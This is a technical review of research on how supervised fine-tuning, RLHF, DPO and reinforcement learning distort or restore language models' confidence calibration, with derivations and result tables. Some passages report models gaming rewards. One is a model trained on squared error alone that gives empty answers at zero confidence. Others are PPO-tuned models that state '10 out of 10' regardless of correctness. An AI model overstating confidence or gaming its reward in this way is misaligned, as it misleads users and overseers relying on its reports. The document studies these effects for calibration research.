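The worst case was a dataset consisting entirely of unknown facts. Between the early stopping point and epoch 50, test accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. On facts that the base model had got right with every prompt, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, but by less.

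Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, and they measured accuracy, so their experiment does not show how fine-tuning affected confidence. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later controlled studies that also found more false statements after fine-tuning on unknown facts, both in long-form text and in individual claims within instruction data.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. That would raise token probability on questions where the model's accuracy has not improved. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that overconfident wrong predictions appear as soon as a model starts to learn facts. It also found that fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly degraded what the model had learned in pre-training, while the new facts took longer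 to learn. Mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data helped only partly.

The cause is still in dispute. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support. *Stick to What You Know* describes a 2026 study that attributes the effect instead to forgetting, which happens when new facts interfere with the stored representations of old ones. If the old knowledge is intact, better training examples could bring it out again. If the new facts have overwritten it, recalibration can lower the model's confidence but cannot restore the right answers.

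### A test of twelve confidence scores

Most fine-tuning does not aim to add facts. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how ordinary fine-tuning affects the confidence scores that practitioners use. It covered English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension questions from SQuAD, and math problems from GSM8K. The study computed twelve scores for each of six models: BART Base, Flan-T5 Base, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 in two sizes, and Qwen 2.5 14B. Some scores use token probabilities, such as the average log probability of the output. Others measure how much several outputs for the same input differ, and three combine both approaches.

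This gives 216 combinations of task, model and score. The study reports that after fine-tuning, 112 got worse (43 significantly) and 104 got better (47 significantly).

The study calls this a change in calibration, but it measures the prediction-rejection ratio. This ratio suits translation, where quality is a matter of degree. Like AUROC, however, it measures only discrimination, so the study does not test calibration in the strict sense.

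The nearly even split is also less informative than it looks, because some of the twelve scores rise with confidence while others, such as entropy, rise with doubt, and the results do not put them on a common scale. For BART on reading questions, the ratio rose by 0.626 for average token probability and fell by 0.638 for token entropy. Both changes probably reflect the same improvement, but the first appears to be counted as better in the totals and the second as worse.

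The starting point is also a problem, because some of the models continued the text before fine-tuning instead of attempting the task, so their confidence scores meant little. On the mathematics problems, each model's ratio before fine-tuning had the same size for every score and did not vary between runs, as one would expect if the model got nothing right. The study therefore also compared the models after one epoch with the same models at the end of training. Of the 216 combinations, 110 got worse, but only two significantly. Most of the clear changes thus came in the first epoch, when the models were learning what the task was.

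#### Confidence that rises without better answers

The study followed individual test examples through training to look more closely at two scores. Average log probability tended towards what it calls relative overconfidence, in which confidence rises while quality falls. With Llama on reading questions, this happened for 51% of examples, while the reverse happened for 12%. Flan-T5 on translation was a clear exception, with 80% of examples moving towards underconfidence.

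Log probability rose during fine-tuning for many outputs, whether or not they improved. For BART on reading questions, an average of 45.5% of examples gained confidence from one epoch to the next without improving in quality, and only 9.5% improved in both. Repeated passes over a small dataset should have this effect. A related explanation, which the study proposes, is that fine-tuning concentrates probability on a single target answer and so raises it for any output that resembles the training data. The study found some support for this in BART, whose confidence was slightly higher on reading and mathematics questions that resembled the training set. Flan-T5 showed this pattern on reading questions in some epochs, but never on mathematics questions.

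The consistency-based score, which measures how much the wording varies across several outputs, tended towards relative underconfidence. For BART on translation, 54% of the examples moved towards relative underconfidence and 6% towards relative overconfidence. This finding is less secure because the score rises as the outputs disagree more. If the study did not reverse the score's sign first, the apparent underconfidence is actually relative overconfidence.

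A last experiment tested how well the scores picked out correct answers to TruthfulQA questions. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell in 35 of 72 combinations of model and score, just under half. Fine-tuning therefore did not make the scores less useful in general, but a practitioner could not have relied on any particular score to keep working.

### The chat format and the model's own answers

Instruction tuning usually introduces a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separated the effect of the template from that of the training. It compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and ran the tuned versions with and without the template.

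Average ECE, measured on the token probabilities of the four options, was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the template and 0.22 with it. Most of the increase therefore came from the training. But the tuned models were finished releases that had gone through more than SFT, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase is due to SFT alone. The template's effect also depended on the confidence measure. When the researchers used P(True) instead, adding the template lowered ECE in three of the six models.

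They then tested whether the model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed each of the four options either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The table shows how much higher the confidence and the ECE were when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The last two columns are from repeating the test with GPT-5.2, a proprietary model.

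| Way of asking | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.16 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Percentage | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | +0.27 | +0.26 | +0.22 | +0.11 |

The open models showed the same effect on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, making the user's answers look better. The researchers interpret the result as the model treating an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. Fine-tuning data could also explain the effect, though the experiment does not test this. The assistant's turns in such data mostly contain good answers, so a model could learn that whatever appears there is probably right.

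The effect suggests copying the model's answer into a user's turn before asking for its confidence. This lowered ECE on average and needs no retraining, but part of the gain may come simply from lower confidence. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on how the model was asked, and still to between 135% and 243% in the user's. When confidence is this inflated, almost anything that lowers it will improve ECE. But for Qwen3 4B, moving the answer to the user's turn cut P(True) by 0.16 on average and left ECE practically unchanged.

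### Epochs, data and the choice of score

The number of epochs is the easiest thing for a practitioner to change. *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports that in ten-epoch runs, the prediction-rejection ratio fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. Its main runs stopped when a validation metric on 100 examples had not risen for two epochs. Such a rule can miss growing overconfidence, as stopping by accuracy does in image classifiers. It is safer to save a checkpoint after each epoch and compare held-out log loss and calibration error as well. This takes more than 100 examples, because at 60% accuracy the standard error of the accuracy alone is about 5 percentage points with that many.

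The amount of data matters too, partly because more examples mean more training steps. With the number of epochs fixed, training on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples gave significantly different ratios in 31 of the 216 combinations. With the number of steps fixed at 2,500, the number fell to 13 combinations.

Gekhman and colleagues found that filtering out unknown facts protected the model during long training without lowering its accuracy. But training only on the facts the model knew best gave lower test accuracy (40.5%) than training on facts for which its most likely answer was right with some prompts and wrong with others (43.6%). According to the same paper, the developers of Llama 3 also matched their instruction data to what the model had learned in pre-training.

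Developers can also keep the questions about facts the model doesn't know and change the answers to "I don't know". In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions that the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, and accuracy stayed there through 50 epochs. The model got better at choosing when to abstain, but it answered only 58.7% of the questions at the early stopping point, so it got about 36% of all questions right, down from 43%. Training a model to state a numerical confidence is a more ambitious version of the same idea. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead changes the training method to self-distillation, in which a copy of the model saved after the first epoch serves as a teacher for the rest of the run.

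The confidence score is best chosen after fine-tuning, because the score that works best can change during training. For Qwen 2.5 14B on translation, a score based on the ratio between the probabilities of the best and a lower-ranked candidate output did well in the first epochs, but the summed probability of the top candidates did better later. Any threshold or confidence estimator fitted before fine-tuning also needs refitting afterwards. Developers who start from a released chat model will probably have to measure its initial calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

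## Preference tuning and reinforcement learning: how maximizing reward distorts confidence

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preferences with an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution.

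RLHF, DPO and RLVR do not use the log loss on answers that explains why base models are calibrated. A reward only scores each answer, and a model can often increase its reward by giving one answer far more probability than its accuracy justifies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after these methods, although its theory does not rule it out.

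### How a reward changes the odds between answers

In preference tuning, developers normally penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a strength $\beta$. For a question $x$, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ over answers $y$ that maximizes

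$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

To find it, define a candidate, with $Z$ as the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective leaves

$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

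The remaining sum is the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy (the reinforcement learning term for a model). *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that DPO has the same optimum under its assumptions about preferences.

For two answers A and B, the odds become

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

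This is the same operation as multiplying an answer's probability by $e^{\tau}$ in the theory of pre-training. The best $\tau$ in pre-training was the one that lowered log loss. In preference tuning, the reward sets $\tau$, so correctness matters only as far as the reward tracks it. The factor grows as $\beta$ shrinks. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the case with no penalty, where the answer with the highest reward gets all the probability. The model's confidence in that answer is then 1, however often it is right.

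The formula does not make overconfidence inevitable. If a reward depends only on tone, and every answer comes in the same mix of tones, tuning changes the wording but leaves semantic confidence unchanged. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes a similar point about diversity: whether the optimum is more concentrated than human responses depends on the reward, the reference model and the target.

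### Two distortions of a calibrated 0.7

On a set of questions with two possible answers, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and A is right 70% of the time. If the reward for A is $2\beta$ higher than the reward for B, tuning multiplies the odds of 7 to 3 by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the probability of A rises to about 0.95. The model still chooses A and is right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 0.25.

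A weak preference can produce such a gap. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the log odds that a rater prefers the first answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of $2\beta$ is 0.2, which corresponds to 55% of raters preferring A.

Suppose instead that the reward grows with the reference model's own log probability, so that $r = \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2$. This squares the 7 to 3 odds on A to 49 to 9, so its probability rises from 0.7 to about 0.84. Raters could produce this reward unintentionally. If 70% of them prefer A and $\beta = 1$, the reward multiplies the reference model's 7 to 3 odds by another 7/3. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces a related bias to the reference model. When the reference model is split 99 to 1 between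 two responses, the tuned model can fail to reflect the minority preference at all, which the paper calls preference collapse.

Temperature scaling can undo only one of these distortions, the squaring of the odds. When each answer is a single token, dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ takes the $T$-th root of the odds, so a temperature of 2 reverses the squaring exactly on every question. A fixed reward gap adds the same amount to the log odds on every question, and the temperature needed to remove it depends on the initial confidence. That temperature is about 11 for an initial confidence of 0.55, 3.4 for 0.7, and 1.9 for 0.9.

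| Calibrated confidence | After a reward gap of $2\beta$ | Same, with $T = 3.36$ | After squared odds | Same, with $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A temperature chosen to correct the middle row leaves the hard questions overconfident and makes the easy ones underconfident. Subtracting 2 from the log odds would work, because a constant gap keeps the questions in order. But real reward gaps vary by question. If they are unrelated to the original confidence, they can change the order, and then no function of the tuned confidence alone can recover the original values.

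### Models before and after preference tuning

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A to D on part of the MMLU test against how often those options were right. The base model was highly calibrated, and the report says post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The model stayed about as capable on a set of exams, averaging 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA improved. The comparison treats post-training as one step, so it doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning on examples.

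*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran et al.) separates the two steps by comparing the semantic confidence of three models from one lineage: the Mistral-7B base model, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were both better calibrated. This is what we would expect if the change of loss causes the miscalibration, since only DPO abandons log loss on the answers. However, the comparison covers only one lineage and one DPO run, so it cannot show how the miscalibration depends on $\beta$ or on the preference data.

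Tuned models may also give a different answer, still confidently, when the question is reworded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base version of Llama 2 with its RLHF-tuned chat version and found the chat model consistently more sensitive to wording. Varying the wording did not substantially improve the base model's calibration, which suggests that it was already well calibrated on each version of a question. Repeated samples from one prompt can therefore agree even when a chat model would answer a paraphrase differently.

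### When one temperature is enough

An early experiment at Anthropic fits the case of squared odds well. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. Since the same temperature worked on each, tuning seems to have raised the odds to roughly the same power on all of them. At a power of 2.5, a confidence of 0.7 becomes 0.89. The paper calls this a quick experiment and warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature cannot fix.

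Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found more mixed results. They tested four tuned models on multiple-choice questions, using the token probabilities of the options as confidence. Three had been trained with DPO, and Xiao and colleagues describe the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model. They calibrated the models on a mixture of three question sets, then tested them on held-out questions from the same mixture and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions.

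| Model | ECE, same mixture | With temperature scaling | ECE, ARC-Challenge | With temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

For Vicuna, the temperature worked even better on the new questions than on the familiar ones. For OLMo 2, it removed more than half of the error on familiar questions but only about an eighth on the new ones. The remaining errors are consistent with tuning having changed the log odds by different amounts on different questions. But a temperature can also transfer badly for reasons unrelated to the reward, and the base models may have had errors of their own.

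Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse that spreads beyond the training pairs, so that the model strongly favours one option whether or not it is correct. They describe the problem as universal, but they chose models for their notably poor calibration. They left out the official tuned release of Llama 3.1 8B because it was decently calibrated in their tests.

### Reward models that prefer high stated confidence

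Reward models can distort stated confidence more directly, because it is part of the text they score. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They attached either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same answer. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the high score, even when the answer was the worse of its pair. A DPO model, which can also serve as a reward model, had the same bias.

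More comparisons from the same kind of rater would not remove such a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a reward model fitted to unlimited data and finds that if raters favour answers that agree with the user, so does the reward. The same reasoning would apply to raters who favour confident answers. Leng and colleagues did not establish that raters' preferences caused the bias. They point out that preference datasets generally contain no explicit confidence scores, so the reward models may have had little data from which to learn what a low score means.

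To see how the bias affects training, Leng and colleagues tuned an SFT version of Llama 3 8B with PPO. One run used ordinary prompts. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored that number along with the answer. The results below cover the confidence the model stated when it answered directly.

| Questions | ECE, SFT | ECE, ordinary PPO | ECE, PPO with confidence prompts | Error rate of that last model |
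|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.225 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.559 |
| Object Counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Professional subjects in MMLU | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.499 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but here ECE fell on four of the six datasets. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on those four, which could have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the confidence scores did not improve. AUROC fell on five of the six. With Mistral 7B, ECE rose on GSM8K, SciQ and CommonsenseQA, but by less than 0.015.

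The run with confidence prompts gives much stronger evidence. On every set, its ECE was almost equal to its error rate, as expected of a model that always states full confidence. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on every set, so the stated confidence had become nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the derivation's terms, the reward favoured "10 out of 10" after any answer, and training shifted probability toward that response.

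### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

RLVR also favours overconfidence, even though its reward depends on correctness (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one) rather than on raters' preferences. Consider again the questions on which A is right 70% of the time and B the other 30%, and suppose the model cannot tell which are which. If it samples A and B in those proportions, its semantic confidence is calibrated and its average reward is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If it always answers A, its average reward is 0.70. Training therefore pushes the semantic confidence from 0.7 towards 1. A KL penalty would stop it earlier. A's average reward is 0.4 higher than B's, so with $\beta = 0.2$ the optimal semantic confidence is 0.95, as in the earlier example.

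This reward also gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model also states its confidence, the reward is the same whether it says 10% or 99%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) make this argument about training in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Kalai and colleagues make the same argument about benchmarks, most of which give zero for both abstentions and wrong answers.

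To measure the result, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR and no KL penalty on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so many answers were uncertain. They then prompted the model for its confidence on held-out questions and on six other datasets.

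| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | Base | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

RLVR probably changed the model's stated confidence in the same way on every dataset, even though the ECE improved on HotpotQA and got worse elsewhere. After RLVR, the ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate, and the AUROC is 0.50. A model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would get exactly these numbers. The base model's figures are consistent with an average stated confidence of about 93%. Only on HotpotQA did accuracy rise enough to outweigh this increase in confidence; it barely changed on the other datasets, so their ECE rose.

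Training on mathematics had a similar effect. ECE on mathematics problems fell from 0.39 to 0.26, but AUROC also fell, from 0.56 to 0.47, and the average Brier score on other subjects rose from 0.46 to 0.49. Measuring only ECE on the training task would therefore have made RLVR look beneficial.

These runs used one model of moderate size. The RLVR training did not require the model to state a confidence, so the reward neither directly favoured writing "100%" nor discouraged it. The experiment did not measure how often the model declined to answer, but Damani and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which reasoning models made more false statements than their base models, especially after training that rewarded only correctness.

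### Signals that survive or improve

The token probabilities of the same RLVR model still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Damani and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in its final answer and got an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 for its stated confidence. Calibration was just as poor as for stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.36. They explain that the model typically settles on an answer while reasoning, so it gives nearly every token a high probability when it writes the answer out. Small differences among these probabilities still ranked the answers fairly well, and recalibration can use that ranking. The ranking was weaker on the six other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.60.

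Some reinforcement learning improves calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) builds its reward without human labels, using the model's token-level confidence, measured as a gap between token probabilities. It reports better calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy. This is surprising at first, because rewarding a model's own confidence resembles the reward that squared the odds.

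The base model's initial calibration may explain this. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are underconfident when they reason step by step on GSM8K, because the most common answer is nearly always right but appears in only a modest share of the samples. If an answer appears in 70% of the samples and is right 95% of the time, squaring the odds raises its semantic confidence to 84%, which is closer to its accuracy. The same reward would make an already calibrated model overconfident. The reward has to compare confidence with whether the answer was correct, as a proper scoring rule does, to move confidence in the right direction from any starting point.

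## Training a model to state accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues built such a comparison into the reward itself. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), replaces the right-or-wrong reward of RLVR, which pays as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with that answer, and finally a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $z$ again as the verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the reward is

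$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

### Why the true probability earns the most

If an answer is right with probability $p$, its squared error averages $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, by the same calculation as for the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right, and this maximum is $p^2$. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model reports 0.7 and 0.40 if it reports 1. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

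The reward needs the term $z$ because without it, the expected reward at the best confidence is $-p(1-p)$, which is zero whether the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score and zero accuracy.

Log loss brings the problem back even with $z$ in place. The expected reward at $c = p$ becomes $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is 0 at $p = 0$, falls to −0.31 near $p = 0.27$, and returns to 0 near $p = 0.65$. So if the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, has a higher expected reward. Damani and colleagues confirmed this on a toy task in which the model had to predict the next draw from five possible outcomes after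 seeing up to five draws. With log loss, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, whereas with squared error it got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log loss version did not collapse, though it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the standard one.

Under this formula, RLCR also gives the model less incentive than RLVR to improve its accuracy on hard questions. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the average reward in RLVR but only 0.0075 in RLCR.

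RLCR corrects only the stated confidence. In the earlier example, where A is right on 70% of the questions and B on the other 30%, stating the best confidence for each answer gives A an average reward of 0.49 and B 0.09. The gap is 0.40, exactly as in RLVR, so training still pushes the model towards answering A every time. Its semantic confidence therefore approaches 1, while its stated confidence is correctly 0.7. The spread of samples can also be trained, but this has been done for another purpose. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to sample from a requested distribution, which sometimes made them worse at arithmetic.

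### What RLCR achieved

The main experiment used the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the same HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs as the RLVR run. Damani and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models, and once with training on mathematics problems. In the table, "elsewhere" is the average over five or six datasets outside the training task.

| Model and training task | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
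|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | RLVR | 61.7% | 0.38 | 0.51 | 50.8% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| | RLCR | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 49.3% | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | RLVR | 62.7% | 0.36 | 0.53 | 65.5% | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| | RLCR | 61.8% | 0.23 | 0.58 | 65.6% | 0.17 | 0.71 |
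| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR reduced accuracy on the training task by less than one percentage point and lowered ECE in every comparison. Part of the improvement comes only from lower confidence overall. After RLCR, OLMo-2's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.24, the same as if it had reported 61% confidence in every answer. Qwen2.5 scored 0.21, slightly better than it would have with the corresponding constant confidence. On other tasks, ECE was still about 0.2, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is large. They also found that the models' confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1 on these tasks.

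The written analysis of possible mistakes contributed less to calibration than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the RLVR model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

As an alternative to RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained a second 7B model as a classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. On HotpotQA the classifier came close to RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. It ranked answers less well than RLCR elsewhere (an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.68) but better on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67). Using a classifier also requires running two large models.

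Brief supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, on 500 solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, closed that gap in mathematics, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues found in the outputs that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. This formatting error looks like lost knowledge if only the answer field is scored. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against it brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

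### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER*, from Cohere Labs, trains a model to state two different probabilities. Before reasoning, the model states how likely it is to solve the problem, and after answering, it states how likely that particular answer is to be right. During training, the model writes 32 responses to each question. If 12 of them are right, the target for the confidence before reasoning is 12/32, or 0.375, in all 32 responses. The target for the confidence after answering is 1 in the 12 right responses and 0 in the other 20. The reward gives a point for a right answer and a point for the correct format, and penalizes the squared error between each stated confidence and its target.

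Training with all the rewards at once failed because of how group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses them. GRPO reinforces a response according to how far its total reward lies above the average for the same question, so a reward component matters only as far as it varies among the responses. Suppose the model states an early confidence of 0.50 before some responses and 0.55 before others, and the target is 0.375. The squared errors differ by only 0.015, while the rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by 1. The signal for the early confidence was too weak, and its values collapsed to a handful and never recovered. A warm-up stage fixes this by rewarding only the early confidence and the format, so that the confidence values spread out before the other rewards are added. Of 500 training steps, the warm-up took 400 for a 7B model and 100 for a 30B model.

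All the models in the comparison were trained on mathematics problems. The other columns show transfer to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and to two sets of factual questions. The ECE is calculated from the confidence given after the answer.

| Model | Method | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | RLVR | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B | RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
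| 7B | CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B | RLVR | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B | RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B | CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

Accuracy on mathematics was 0.9 points below RLVR's for the 7B model and 1.6 points below for the 30B model. The mathematics results somewhat overstate every method's performance, because the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report results. They did not do this for the other datasets. AUROC improved less consistently. At 30B, RLCR's AUROC on mathematics was slightly higher than CALIBER's (0.807 against 0.797).

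*CALIBER* attributes the gains to training each confidence on the right target, which is the success rate on the question before reasoning and the verdict on the single response after the answer. It tests this by swapping the two targets. In theory, the swap should harm only the confidence stated after the answer. Before reasoning, the verdicts on single responses average out to the success rate, so the best report stays the same and the training signal only gets noisier. After the answer, a target of 0.375 for all 32 responses to a question rewards the same confidence whether the response is right or wrong. In the experiment, the swapped version had a higher ECE on all three unfamiliar datasets at both model sizes. With the 7B model on SimpleQA, for example, ECE was 0.529 with the swap and 0.296 without it. On mathematics, the swapped 7B model did marginally better.

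In the 30B model, the early confidence averaged between 0.88 and 0.94 on every dataset, although accuracy ranged from 5% on SimpleQA to 82% on mathematics. On SimpleQA, it averaged 0.878 before right answers and 0.876 before wrong ones. These results count against the paper's suggestion that the model learns to judge from the question alone how solvable it is, and that this judgement helps under distribution shift. The confidence after the answer did respond to the reasoning. On every dataset, it fell further from the early confidence when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

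### Returning to log loss after preference tuning

RLCR and CALIBER need a reinforcement learning run. For models that have already been preference-tuned, Xiao and colleagues propose a simpler method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, which briefly returns to log loss. They trained adapters for the four tuned models on which they had tested temperature scaling, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions for five epochs. They computed the loss only on the letter of the correct option.

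| Model | ECE, same mixture: temperature | ECE, same mixture: fine-tuning | ECE, ARC-Challenge: temperature | ECE, ARC-Challenge: fine-tuning | Accuracy gain from fine-tuning (same mixture / ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 1.8 / 1.9 points |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 1.4 / 9.4 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 4.0 / 4.5 points |
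| Mistral 7B | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 1.8 / 3.0 points |

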